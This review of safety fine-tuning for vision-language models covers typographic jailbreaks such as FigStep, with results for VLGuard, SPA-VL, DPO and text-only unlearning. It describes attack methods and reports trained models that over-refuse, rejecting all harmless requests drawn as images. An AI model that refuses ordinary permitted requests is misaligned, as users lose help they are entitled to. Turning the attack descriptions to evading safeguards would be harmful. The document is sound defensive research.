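For the second-round version, Zong and colleagues added 5,000 harmless examples from the model's original training data, which lowered the share of refusals to a quarter. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on this mixture for three passes. With a batch size of 128, this took fewer than 200 updates, and under an hour on two A100 GPUs for the 7B model. For the mixed version, they added VLGuard to the full visual training data, where it made up about 0.3% of LLaVA's examples and 0.1% of MiniGPT-v2's. The table shows the results as percentages.

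| Model | Safety data | FigStep success | Harmful VLGuard test images answered | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 90.4 | 72.6 | 91.2 |
| | afterwards | 0.0 | 0.2 | 80.8 |
| | mixed in | 0.0 | 0.9 | 82.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | none | 92.9 | 55.9 | 85.2 |
| | afterwards | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.2 |
| | mixed in | 0.0 | 0.9 | 84.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | none | 93.6 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
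| | afterwards | 2.0 | 12.4 | 81.2 |
| | mixed in | 0.0 | 10.2 | 84.0 |

Zong and colleagues measured the drop on FigStep by counting refusal phrases, but it also appears when a classifier, Llama Guard, judges the replies. By that measure, the attack success rate on the 7B model fell from 88.8% before training to zero afterwards. The team tested only one reply per request, with the model always choosing its most likely next token, so some requests could still succeed if given five attempts with random sampling, as Gong and colleagues did.

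After training, MiniGPT-v2 still answered more than 10% of VLGuard's own harmful test images but almost none of FigStep's. It therefore refused FigStep's images more reliably than new images from the collections it had trained on, which is one reason to question what the near-zero FigStep rate measures.

Zong and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data from 100 to 2,000 examples while keeping the harmless data fixed. A small number of safety examples was enough to make the model refuse most plain harmful requests. More examples helped mainly against requests that included a phrase pushing the model to start by agreeing. They reported these results only for typed requests, so the experiment doesn't show how many examples the model would have needed to resist FigStep.

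Zong and colleagues also tested whether refusal extends to kinds of harm absent from the fine-tuning data. They trained a model on 500 images after removing everything related to privacy, and it still refused all the privacy-related harmful images in the test set.

The trained LLaVA models scored about as well as the originals on two visual question-answering benchmarks, but the training may have weakened other abilities. Wang and colleagues tested models on MM-Vet, which scores free-form answers on skills such as reading, arithmetic and spatial reasoning. Training with VLGuard lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 33.0 to 28.8 and MiniGPT-4's from 26.7 to 17.5. They attributed the drop partly to the short answers in existing training data. With their own mixture, Robust-VLGuard, which has longer harmless answers, LLaVA scored 30.3 and MiniGPT-4 scored 26.9. They also trained a different part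 of the model, so the longer answers may not explain all of the improvement.

### Harmless data and the timing of training

The harmless examples in the training data strongly affect how often a model refuses harmless questions. When Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard alone, the share of harmless XSTest questions it answered fell from 91.2% to 41.6%. VLGuard includes about 1,000 ordinary answers, but they concern everyday pictures, so they do little to train the model to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous.

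Adding the 5,000 LLaVA examples brought the share of XSTest's safe questions that the model answered back up to 80.8%. That is below the original LLaVA but above the 74.0% for Vicuna, its underlying language model. Images weren't necessary in the added data, since 5,000 text-only examples from a general instruction set gave 81.1%. Both additions made the model slightly more likely to answer harmful questions. The model trained on VLGuard alone refused all 200 of XSTest's harmful questions, while the one with LLaVA data answered 6.0% of them and the one with text-only data answered 8.5%.

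In their 2024 study of forgetting during visual training, Lee and colleagues compared the two timings more directly. They either mixed VLGuard into the visual training of the vision-language model they had built from Llama-2-Chat or added it in a second round. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for FigStep and two typed test sets, the share of harmless XSTest questions refused, and accuracy on MME, a visual benchmark.

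| Safety data | FigStep | Typed, plain requests | Typed, evasive requests | Harmless questions refused | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 26.2 | 58.1 | 19.6 | 61.2 |
| Mixed in | 0.0 | 15.8 | 48.6 | 21.2 | 61.2 |
| Afterwards | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 2.0 |

Both timings stopped FigStep attacks completely, but their other effects differed greatly. The second round made the model refuse almost every harmful typed request and most harmless questions. Its MME score fell sharply, while its scores on two other visual benchmarks fell by only about three and five points. Because the scoring required an exact match to the correct answer, the model may have stopped answering in the expected form rather than lost its ability to interpret images.

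Zong and colleagues had found hardly any difference between the two timings, probably because they mixed 5,000 harmless examples into the second round. Lee and colleagues appear to have used VLGuard alone, and their 73.2% refusal rate is much closer to the 58.4% that Zong and colleagues got without harmless data. The two teams started from different language models, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests a second round does little damage if it includes enough harmless examples.

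The mixed-in model refused every FigStep picture but still answered 15.8% of plain typed requests and nearly half of the evasive ones. The tests used different requests, so the refusal rates aren't directly comparable. Still, they show that training on pictures can make refusal stronger for pictures than for typed text, the reverse of the usual problem.

XSTest probably understates over-refusal in these models because its questions have no images. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, adding a blank picture made some commercial models refuse more harmless questions. A blank picture also raised the refusal rate of the open model Qwen3-VL-8B by about 30 points. A model trained on 2,000 refusals, all with pictures, could have the same weakness, and a text-only test would miss it. VLGuard's harmless test questions include images, but they ask about ordinary things, such as a person's facial expression.

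### Writing in the training images

The main safety training sets contain very little that looks like FigStep's pictures of plain text.

| Training set | Size | Source of the images | Writing in the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | about 3,000 pairs on 2,000 images | five existing image collections | 600 memes and 200 advertisements |
| SPA-VL | 93,258 preference examples on 31,894 images | a large web collection | five words at most, after filtering |
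| BeaverTails-V | about 30,000 preference examples | web search | some, with no count |
| HoliSafe | 10,215 pairs on 4,893 images | earlier safety sets and AI-generated images | some, with no count |
| Robust-VLGuard | 2,000 safety and 4,467 general examples | VLGuard and general image sets | VLGuard's memes and advertisements, plus harmless charts and tables |

Memes and advertisements make up 40% of the images in VLGuard, and most of these probably contain text. But that text is usually a comment on a picture or an advertising claim, and rarely a request for instructions from a chatbot. None of VLGuard's five source collections consists of written requests.

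Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built the *SPA-VL* dataset from images in LAION-5B, a web collection with many slides and book pages. To focus it on visual content, they used text-recognition software to drop every image with more than five words. This filter would have removed almost any image containing a full written request.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched the web for pictures in 20 categories of harm to build BeaverTails-V, the dataset described in *Safe RLHF-V*. None of the categories is for images of text, but their guide to rating severity mentions derogatory memes and step-by-step instructions for making fake IDs, so some of the pictures must contain writing. The dataset has about 30,000 training examples and 590 test examples, according to *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026).

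HoliSafe reuses images from VLGuard, SPA-VL and a third safety dataset, and adds AI-generated images for categories such as identity data and medical advice. It sorts its examples by whether the image and the typed text are each safe, and has no separate class for text inside images.

Robust-VLGuard came closest to turning typed safety data into images. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 typed safety instructions from earlier work on language models and paired half of them with random photographs, but the harmful words stayed in the typed prompt and the photographs were unrelated to them. The dataset also includes 467 questions about charts and tables, which the model should answer normally even though the images contain writing.

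Full requests written inside images appear mainly in test sets such as FigStep. The zero on FigStep therefore came from training on photographs, memes and advertisements. The model may have learned a general lesson about harmful content in pictures, or it may have picked up a simpler cue.

The typed text in the training examples may also make them less effective at teaching models to refuse requests inside images. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) examined 1,400 HoliSafe test cases in which the picture and the typed text each look harmless, but some of the combinations are harmful. Even so, the best of 14 models, using only the typed text, ranked harmful cases above harmless ones with a score of 0.914, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Seven of the models did better from the text alone than from the scene. HoliSafe's training and test examples came from the same process, so a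 model could learn much of the right behaviour from the typed words. That would help little with a rendered-text request, because its typed words are neutral.

Ji and colleagues found a related weakness in SPA-VL, concluding that its pictures add little to the harm. When they gave Qwen2-VL-7B the dataset's questions, 10.8% of its replies were unsafe with the pictures and 4.0% without. On BeaverTails-V, the rates were 27.6% and 3.6%. But attaching any picture can change how often a model refuses, so even the smaller increase on SPA-VL may not come entirely from what the pictures show.

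### Learning from pairs of answers

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model only the reply it should give. Preference optimization also shows it a worse reply to the same image and question. The most common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

L_DPO = − E log σ( β [ log (π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log (π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ] )

Here x is the image and question together, y_w is the preferred answer, and y_l is the rejected one. π_θ is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. E is the average over the dataset, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly the loss reacts to changes from the starting model.

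The two models are identical at the start, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the loss falls to 0.31 with β at 0.1, the value Zhang, Chen and colleagues used when training all the weights. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it would fall just as much if both answers became less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability fell by 10 more.

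Zhang, Chen and colleagues built SPA-VL by collecting answers from 12 models and having GPT-4 with vision choose the better of two on harmlessness and helpfulness. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and they dropped pairs with inconsistent verdicts or ties. A safety classifier flagged 42.2% of the rejected answers and 11.7% of the preferred ones as unsafe. More than half of the rejected answers were therefore safe, so many of the pairs must train models to do something other than refuse.

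The variety of answers was important. In a test with about 10,000 pairs, a model trained on answers from only the three safest models answered 32.5% of harmful requests typed as plain text, while one trained on answers from all 12 models answered 0.6%. A model seems to learn more from these pairs when some of the rejected answers are clearly bad.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested the training on MM-SafetyBench's typographic images, which show a harmful key phrase in black on white. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of these before training, 0.6% after DPO and none after PPO, an older method that first trains a separate model to score answers. The percentages move in steps of about 0.6 points, which suggests that there were 168 questions and that 0.6% represents one harmful answer. With DPO, 1,000 training pairs lowered the rate only to 17.9%, while 5,000 lowered it to 4.2% and 10,000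 to 2.4%.

They also compared training only the language model with training the connector as well, and concluded that the connector helps the model detect harmful content in images. For typographic pictures under DPO, the two setups differed by one question. For typographic pictures joined to a generated scene, training the connector cut harmful answers from nine to two under DPO but raised them from three to five under PPO. These numbers are too small to show much about the connector's role in reading harmful text.

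This kind of training worked less well against FigStep. Lee and colleagues applied DPO with SPA-VL to a vision-language model built on Tulu-2, a language model with the same architecture as Llama 2 but no earlier preference training. FigStep's success rate fell from 94.8% to 21.0%, whereas VLGuard had reduced it to zero on their Llama-2-Chat model. The Tulu-2 model also refused more harmless XSTest questions after training, with the rate rising from 14.4% to 42.0%.

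Several differences could explain why VLGuard did better than SPA-VL on FigStep. VLGuard includes many direct refusals and images containing text, while SPA-VL has fewer clear refusals and almost no images containing text. The starting models and training methods also differed. An experiment that applied both training methods to the same images, with and without text, could separate these causes.

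SPA-VL's preferences also combine two goals in one choice, since the better answer may be the safer one or the more useful one. Ji and colleagues had annotators rank the answers in BeaverTails-V separately for helpfulness and safety. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then looked for weights that solve

min_θ max_{λ ≥ 0} [ −J_R(θ) + λ J_C(θ) ]

J_R is the average helpfulness score, and J_C is the average harm score, which has a limit of zero. The penalty λ grows when J_C exceeds this limit, giving safety more weight in training, and shrinks when J_C is below it, shifting the emphasis to helpfulness. Ji and colleagues capped λ because training could collapse without a cap.

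GPT-4o then compared the replies of the trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with those of the original. On MM-SafetyBench, it preferred the trained model's replies 72.0% of the time for safety and 77.4% for helpfulness. DPO on the safety rankings alone did slightly better on safety, at 76.6%. The helpfulness score doesn't depend on whether a reply is harmful, so a bare refusal scores low, and the trained model must have been giving fuller replies. Win rates don't measure how many harmful requests the model still answered, so it's unclear from them whether this method would do better than 21% on FigStep.

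## Training on typed text alone

Safety data with images are slow and expensive to collect, while typed examples of harmful requests are plentiful. The language model processes both the text and the images a user sends, so better safety training on typed text might teach it to refuse harmful requests in either form.

Two results from 2024 seem to conflict on whether training on typed text alone protects a model against image attacks. Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on typed safety examples, and the FigStep attack still succeeded 87.0% of the time. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues trained the same model on typed examples with a different objective, and the success rates of two image attacks fell below 8%.

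### Refusals learned without images

Zong and colleagues combined typed safety examples from earlier work on Llama models with 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's training data, and trained on them with the usual supervised loss. For comparison, they also trained on VLGuard with the same 5,000 examples. The table shows the percentage of requests that the model answered without a refusal phrase.

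| Safety data | AdvBench, typed | AdvBench, with a phrase pushing the model to agree | Harmless image, harmful typed instruction | Harmful image | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 78.3 | 87.5 | 72.6 | 90.4 |
| Typed only | 0.0 | 8.9 | 85.1 | 56.6 | 87.0 |
| VLGuard | 0.0 | 13.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

On typed requests the typed data worked at least as well as VLGuard. On FigStep they made a difference of only three points.

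The column for harmless images is the most informative because the harm there is in the typed instruction. The model could have refused without understanding the picture, yet it answered 85.1% of the time. This may be partly because VLGuard's instructions are less blunt than AdvBench's and refer to the image. Even so, poor reading of images can't fully explain why the training failed to carry over. The model seems to have learned to refuse harmful requests that came without a picture.

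The training mixture may have taught the model to answer whenever the input included an image. Every refusal in the mixture came without an image, while most of LLaVA's ordinary examples pair an image with a helpful answer. VLGuard breaks this pattern because its refusals come with images. Zong and colleagues could have tested this explanation by replacing the LLaVA examples with harmless typed ones. They made that replacement in a VLGuard run but report no such run for the typed safety data.

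### The unlearning objective

Chakraborty and colleagues used unlearning, which lowers the probability of harmful answers as well as raising that of refusals. They minimised

L = −0.5 L_harm + L_safe + L_keep

L_harm and L_safe are both the supervised loss that Zong and colleagues used. L_harm applies it to a harmful answer to a harmful request, and L_safe to a safe reply to the same request, such as a one-line refusal. The third part is

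L_keep = KL( p_0(· | z) ‖ p_θ(· | z) )

where z is a harmless input, p_θ is the model in training, and p_0 is a frozen copy of the original.

The minus sign before L_harm reverses its usual effect, so training makes the harmful answer less likely. A harmful token contributes −0.35 to the total if the model gives it a probability of 50%, and −2.3 if the probability is 1%. The contribution falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, and training that goes too far can leave a model writing nonsense.

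L_safe trains the model to produce a different response in place of the harmful answer. L_keep measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on harmless inputs have moved from the original model's, and is zero if they haven't moved.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained the text-only version on harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of typed requests with answers, and harmless ones from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained the language model with LoRA and froze the image encoder and connector.

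### Typed data against image data

They compared training on typed text with three kinds of training on images, all of which used ordinary visual questions as the harmless data. Two used FigStep's images, one with the unlearning objective and the other with supervised refusals. The third used supervised refusals on JailbreakV, a broader collection of attacks that pair images with text, some of which are similar to FigStep.

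The table gives attack success rates in per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The classifier Llama Guard judged whether attacks succeeded in the first three tests, and people judged this for FigStep. Jailbreak in Pieces pairs harmless typed text with altered images that carry the harmful content.

| Training | Typed requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailbreakV subset | FigStep | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
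| None | 16.2 | 75.7 | 37.5 | 53.8 | – |
| Unlearning, typed data | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Unlearning, FigStep | 11.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 | 4.6 | 14.7 |
| Supervised, FigStep | 15.1 | 61.1 | 38.2 | 30.8 | 13.7 |
| Supervised, JailbreakV | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 16.5 | 14.3 |

Text-only unlearning had the lowest attack success rate on every test except FigStep, where unlearning on FigStep's own images did about as well. It took roughly a sixth as long as unlearning with images on the same GPU, probably because each image adds hundreds of vectors to an example. On LLaVA-1.6, a later model built on a different language model, it cut the success rate of Jailbreak in Pieces from 54.9% to 2.1%.

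The FigStep column should be read with caution. Three volunteers each rated 252 replies for the whole study, or about 17 per model and test set if the replies were evenly spread. Two of the models had also been trained on FigStep's images, because Chakraborty and colleagues didn't split that small set into training and test parts.

That makes the 30.8% for supervised training on FigStep rather strange. The model had trained on those same images, paired with refusals, and it still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the ones people checked. VLGuard had brought the rate to zero on the same model without any FigStep images. The supervised run also looks unusually weak next to a newer experiment in *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* (2025), which used supervised training on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 500 requests drawn in FigStep's style and some harmless VLGuard examples. Afterwards, an attack that used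 a different style of embedded text succeeded only 26% of the time.

The supervised run's 61.1% on Jailbreak in Pieces is less surprising, since pictures of plain text have little in common with that attack's images.

Chakraborty and colleagues think unlearning generalises better than supervised training because supervised training teaches the model to give a fixed reply that may be far from what it would naturally write, which encourages it to memorise the examples. They also argue that a supervised model that starts a harmful answer tends to continue, because each harmful word makes the next more likely. A model trained by unlearning can stop partway, as in their example of a reply that begins to go along with a drug-related request and then declines it.

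The loss did matter when the data were the same. With FigStep's pictures, switching from supervised training to unlearning lowered the attack success rate on Jailbreak in Pieces from 61.1% to 28.5%. But keeping the supervised loss and switching to the broader JailbreakV data lowered it to 7.9%, almost as low as text-only unlearning. Broader data had the larger effect here, and Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that coverage of harms matters more than whether the data include images.

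Text-only unlearning reduced ordinary abilities only slightly by the paper's measures. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on visual questions stayed at about 68%. A separate model that estimates how much people would like a reply scored the answers to TruthfulQA. The average score fell from 0.49 to 0.31 for LLaVA-1.5, but only from 1.25 to 1.20 for LLaVA-1.6. Neither the visual questions nor TruthfulQA is designed to measure over-refusal.

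### A replication on the full FigStep set

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) repeated the text-only training with the same loss and weights, using 1,500 harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF and 617 questions from TruthfulQA. They then tested three models from 2023, LLaVA-1.5-7B, InstructBLIP-7B and IDEFICS-9B, on all 500 FigStep images. Each model connects images to its language model in a different way.

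FigStep's success rate fell below 5% on all three models, whether measured by counting refusal phrases or by using Llama Guard. On LLaVA, it fell from 86% to 1%.

This narrows down why the two 2024 results differ. The model and test images were the same as in Zong and colleagues' experiment, so they can't explain the difference. The scoring method can't either, because both teams counted refusal phrases, and the gap between 87.0% and about 1% is far too large to come from different phrase lists.

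The remaining differences are in the training, which used different losses, typed harmful examples and harmless examples. The harmless examples may matter as much as the loss. Balaji and colleagues used only typed ones, so their model never learned to associate images with answering. Neither they nor Chakraborty and colleagues report results for plain supervised training on the same typed data, a comparison that would separate the effect of the loss from that of the examples.

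### How broadly the models refuse

FigStep's own questions suggest that the unlearned models were refusing rather widely. Its three topics of legal, financial and health advice make up 150 of the 500 questions. A success rate below 5% means fewer than 25 answers in total. The models must therefore have declined at least 126 of the 150 advice questions, or given replies that contained a refusal phrase. Many people would want an answer to some of these. (The same applies to VLGuard's zero.)

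A further reason to suspect this in LLaVA-1.5 is that Gong and colleagues found that its last-layer hidden states for harmful and harmless questions overlapped when the questions were pictures. If the model barely distinguishes the two, training that makes it refuse nearly all the harmful pictures should also make it refuse many harmless ones.

Balaji and colleagues' analysis of the model's hidden states doesn't rule out that text-only unlearning makes it refuse harmless images too. They compared hidden states before and after unlearning, using a similarity score where 1 means no change. For harmful images in LLaVA the score was 0.95, although the model had gone from answering most FigStep images to refusing almost all of them. They infer that unlearning changed when the model refuses but not how it represents the images. If the model refuses more readily without distinguishing harmful from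 harmless images any better, it would refuse harmless ones too. A test with harmless text in FigStep's format would settle the question, and accuracy on questions about photographs can't replace that test.

### Harm that shows in the typed prompt

Visual leakage can also make text-only training look more effective than it is. In many image safety tests, the typed prompt already reveals the harm that the image is supposed to carry, as when a picture of a bomb comes with a typed question about building one. A model can refuse on the words alone, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence of how well it handles images. The HoliSafe cases examined in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* had a similar weakness, since a model could identify most of the harmful ones without seeing the picture.

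Some of Chakraborty and colleagues' results are probably inflated because the typed text reveals the harmful intent. One of the typed prompts they print is an open request for ways to profit from people's fears through fake security services, and text-only unlearning should handle that whatever the image shows. In Jailbreak in Pieces the typed text is meant to be harmless, but one of their examples of an image attack includes a request for ways to get the pictured objects onto a plane undetected, which is suspicious even without the image.

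Harmful wording in the typed prompt can't explain the FigStep results, because that prompt is neutral and the same for every question. The harmful request is in the image. When a model trained only on typed text refuses it, some effect of the training has carried over from text to images, even if that effect is only a greater tendency to refuse.

Leakage also doesn't guarantee that text-only training will work. Zong and colleagues paired harmless images with harmful typed instructions, which is about as much leakage as a test can have, and their text-trained model still answered 85.1% of the instructions.

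### Other pictures of text

Balaji and colleagues also tested the unlearned models on a new set of text images. They describe 90 pictures of 11 types, including role play, obfuscated text and several languages. The typed training data had covered the pictures' topics. The table shows the results in per cent. "CrossInf" is their modified training method, at the setting that produced the fewest replies without a refusal phrase.

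| Model | No refusal phrase, standard | Unsafe by Llama Guard, standard | No refusal phrase, CrossInf | Unsafe by Llama Guard, CrossInf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2 | 16.3 | 47.1 | 0.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 57.7 | 19.2 | 13.5 | 0.0 |
| IDEFICS | 64.4 | 39.4 | 3.8 | 0.0 |

With standard unlearning, most replies contained no refusal. Balaji and colleagues conclude that these images bring back most of the harmful behaviour and that the unlearning was shallow. The figures support a weaker claim, because a reply without a refusal phrase may still be useless to the user, and unlearned models often produce repetitive or incoherent text. The main results also give no rates for the original models on these images, so it is hard to tell how much the training protected the models. The percentages don't match whole numbers out of 90 (69.2% would be 62.3 images), so the size of the test is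 uncertain.

Llama Guard's lower figures have the opposite problem, because the classifier misses many unsafe replies. Balaji and colleagues had three people label 175 replies from their experiments. Llama Guard caught only 51% of the replies that people called unsafe, and 26% of the unsafe replies from unlearned models. Searching for refusal phrases caught 72% of the unsafe replies, but 31% of the replies it flagged were not unsafe. The true rates on the new images probably lie between the two columns, which is still well above the FigStep results.

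CrossInf trains only some parts of the language model. It estimates how strongly each part links the typed harmful examples to a small sample of harmful images, then applies the unlearning loss only to the parts with the highest scores. The method therefore needs some images to choose the parts, but the model never trains on them. The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they appear, because Llama Guard misses so much. At another setting, 98.1% of IDEFICS's replies contained no refusal phrase, yet Llama Guard found none unsafe. A model that almost never refuses and almost never answers harmfully is probably not producing sensible replies.

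### Newer models and mixed data

Chakraborty and colleagues found no benefit in adding images, but their image data covered fewer harms than their typed data. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Words Before Pixels*, made a closer comparison by preparing VLGuard's examples in several forms. The text-only form replaces the image with a written description and keeps the original question. Another pairs the image with text based on its caption.

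They used negative preference optimization, an unlearning loss that resembles DPO but needs only the rejected answer. The table shows the percentage of requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B refused or answered irrelevantly.

| Unlearning examples | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 10.6 |
| 1,000 with image and question | 35.3 | 15.9 |
| 1,000 text-only | 58.8 | 26.0 |
| 341 image-only | 35.5 | 21.5 |
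| 500 with image and question, 500 text-only | 46.6 | 16.8 |
| 500 with image and question, 1,000 text-only | 97.5 | 35.1 |

Training on 1,000 text-only examples suppressed more harmful answers than training on 1,000 of the original image-and-question pairs, but it also spoiled more replies to harmless requests. The best mixture of the two did far better on harmful requests than either kind alone, though some of the gain may come from its having 50% more examples.

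In their second experiment, the researchers also converted the harmless training examples to text, and the advantage of text-only data disappeared. Text-only training then reached 46.3% on harmful requests, and image-and-question training reached 46.0%. This is another sign that the form of the harmless examples affects the outcome.

Converting half of the examples worked much better, at least when Yao and colleagues chose them by how strongly the loss depended on the image. For each example they computed

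G = (1/n) Σ_k |∂ℓ/∂v_k|

where ℓ is the example's loss, v_k is one of the n values that make up the image, and G is the average sensitivity of the loss to those values. They recomputed the scores during training and turned the examples with the highest G into text. The model then rejected or missed 97.6% of harmful requests and 30.5% of harmless ones. The second figure is nearly three times the original model's, which is a high price for an assistant that people use for ordinary questions.

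Yao and colleagues also tested InternVL3-8B, a newer model. Unlearning on image-and-question pairs alone made it reject or fail to answer nearly every harmless request, but adding text to the pairs avoided most of that damage. Because VLGuard has few pictures of full written requests, neither model's results show directly how it would respond to a request written inside an image.

For Qwen3-VL, which is newer still, the evidence on text-only unlearning concerns facts rather than harmful requests. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, trained it and the older Llama-3.2-Vision to forget facts about 250 people, landmarks and other subjects, such as where Taylor Swift was born. They then asked each question once with the subject's name and once with a photograph. Training on typed text carried over poorly to the photographs, while training with photographs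 also worked on typed questions. Balaji and colleagues had found the reverse for harmful requests, with text-only unlearning carrying over better to images than image unlearning did to text.

Whether a model first learned something from text or from images may be part of the explanation. According to *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025), unlearning a fact in the form in which the model learned it has a similar effect on text and images, while unlearning it in the other form carries over unevenly. Models presumably learn most instructions for causing harm from text, which would favour unlearning them with typed text.

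To answer a question about a face in a photograph, the model also has to identify the person, whereas it only has to read a request rendered as text. Training on typed text may not change how the model links a face to facts about that person.

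## What a model has learned when it refuses every harmful image of text

After fine-tuning on VLGuard, LLaVA-1.5 no longer answered any of FigStep's pictures. A model could get that result by reading the words and judging the request, or by refusing every picture of text. FigStep's success rate can't distinguish the two, because every request in the test counts as harmful. Researchers have since tested trained models on harmless requests in the same layout, examined the training data and reworded the typed prompts. Most results suggest the early fine-tuned models relied on much cruder rules than "refuse harmful requests".

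### A two-by-two test

A fairer test uses harmful requests and harmless ones on similar topics, and gives the model each request both as typed text and as an image. The table shows invented refusal rates (%) for three imaginary models.

| Imaginary model | Harmful, typed | Harmless, typed | Harmful, rendered | Harmless, rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the content in both forms | 95 | 5 | 94 | 7 |
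| Refuses all images of text | 95 | 5 | 99 | 98 |
| Answers most images of text | 95 | 5 | 15 | 3 |

The refusal gap compares only the harmful requests. It is 1 point for the model that judges content and −4 points for the one that refuses all images of text, so blanket refusal looks slightly better than judgement. Only the last column reveals the problem. A simple way to include it is to compute, separately for typed and rendered requests,

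harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

All three models have a harm gap of 90 points for typed requests. For rendered requests, the gap is 87 points for the model that judges content, 1 point for the blanket refuser and 12 points for the model that answers most images. Training has taught a model to treat typed and rendered requests alike only if its refusal gap is near zero and its harm gap is about the same for both.

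In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) defined the harm gap for text-only models given disguised requests. One of their four models refused 92% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests in plain text, but 99% of both when the requests were disguised. Across the four models, refusal rates varied by only 8 percentage points on disguised harmful requests, but by 69 on disguised harmless ones. The models would therefore have scored about the same on a test with only disguised harmful requests.

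The harmless requests need the same layout and accompanying prompt as the harmful ones. Typing the harmless requests with that prompt also helps, since the prompt itself can cause refusals. On two of the four text models, the instructions that came with the disguised text shrank the harm gap more than the disguise did.

Few benchmarks include harmless requests in the format of an attack, because over-refusal benchmarks mostly use ordinary questions and attack benchmarks mostly use harmful ones.

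### Harmless requests in FigStep's layout

One study, *DREAM* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), provides results for the rendered half of the table for models trained on VLGuard. The researchers took 50 FigStep requests, had GPT-4o rewrite each one as something harmless, and checked the rewrites by hand. For example, instructions for making illegal drugs became instructions for making soap. They then drew the new requests in FigStep's layout and had GPT-4o judge the models' replies.

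The table gives their results as percentages. MOSSBench is a set of 300 harmless requests with images, many of which look risky. DREAM is the researchers' own training method.

| Model | Safety training | Harmful FigStep answered | Harmless FigStep refused | MOSSBench refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 62 | 0 | 2.0 |
| | VLGuard | 0 | 100 | 82.0 |
| | DREAM | 8 | 4 | 16.3 |
| InternVL2-8B | none | 54 | 0 | 4.7 |
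| | VLGuard | 0 | 100 | 67.7 |
| | DREAM | 12 | 0 | 27.3 |
| InternVL2-26B | none | 50 | 0 | 8.3 |
| | VLGuard | 0 | 100 | 79.3 |
| | DREAM | 8 | 6 | 21.0 |

All three VLGuard-trained models refused all 50 harmless requests. The sample is small, but a model with a true refusal rate below 94% on such requests would refuse all 50 less than 5% of the time. So the models' score of zero on FigStep is not evidence that they judged the text in the images, which they may not have needed to read.

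The more familiar over-refusal checks would not have revealed this. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that two VLGuard-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B refused only 2.7% and 4.5% of VLGuard's harmless test questions. *Compositional Unalignment* measures over-refusal on the same questions. They come from the same source as the training data and are about ordinary pictures, so they don't test how a model responds to a harmless page of text.

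A model can get a perfect FigStep score without additional training. Liu and colleagues also tested AdaShield, which adds a warning to the typed prompt and leaves the model unchanged. On all three models, it reduced FigStep's success rate to zero but made the models refuse 100% of the harmless versions.

DREAM gave a much better balance, although it used VLGuard's own images and questions and changed only the replies. A stronger teacher model listed the risks it found in the typed instruction, the rest of the typed text, the picture and any writing in the picture. It then wrote a reply that pointed out those risks and helped as far as was safe. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on these replies and 5,000 ordinary examples, then ran three rounds of DPO, in which the model wrote 20 replies per question and the teacher's scores determined which reply was preferred and which was rejected.

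After this training, the models answered 4 to 6 of the 50 harmful requests and refused 0 to 3 of the harmless ones. They were somewhat less safe than models trained on VLGuard, but they could still read a list. Gong and colleagues had seen overlap between LLaVA-1.5's hidden states for harmful and harmless questions shown as images. Since the same model now treated the two kinds of image very differently, either its hidden states already contained a usable difference despite the overlap, or training can create one.

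### Taking VLGuard apart

If VLGuard mostly teaches blanket refusal, a model should be able to score well on FigStep without much of the dataset's careful content. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* by changing one part of the dataset at a time. They trained four LLaVA models on each version plus 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's training data, and counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

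The table gives results for two of the models as percentages. The XSTest columns show how many of that benchmark's harmless typed questions each model answered.

| Training data | LLaVA-1.5-7B, FigStep success | LLaVA-1.5-7B, XSTest answered | LLaVA-NeXT Llama-3-8B, FigStep success | LLaVA-NeXT Llama-3-8B, XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 100.0 | 92.0 | 99.8 | 90.4 |
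| VLGuard | 0.0 | 77.2 | 0.0 | 82.8 |
| Two-question conversations split up | 0.0 | 78.8 | 0.0 | 82.8 |
| VLGuard's harmless questions removed | 0.0 | 76.8 | 0.0 | 82.8 |
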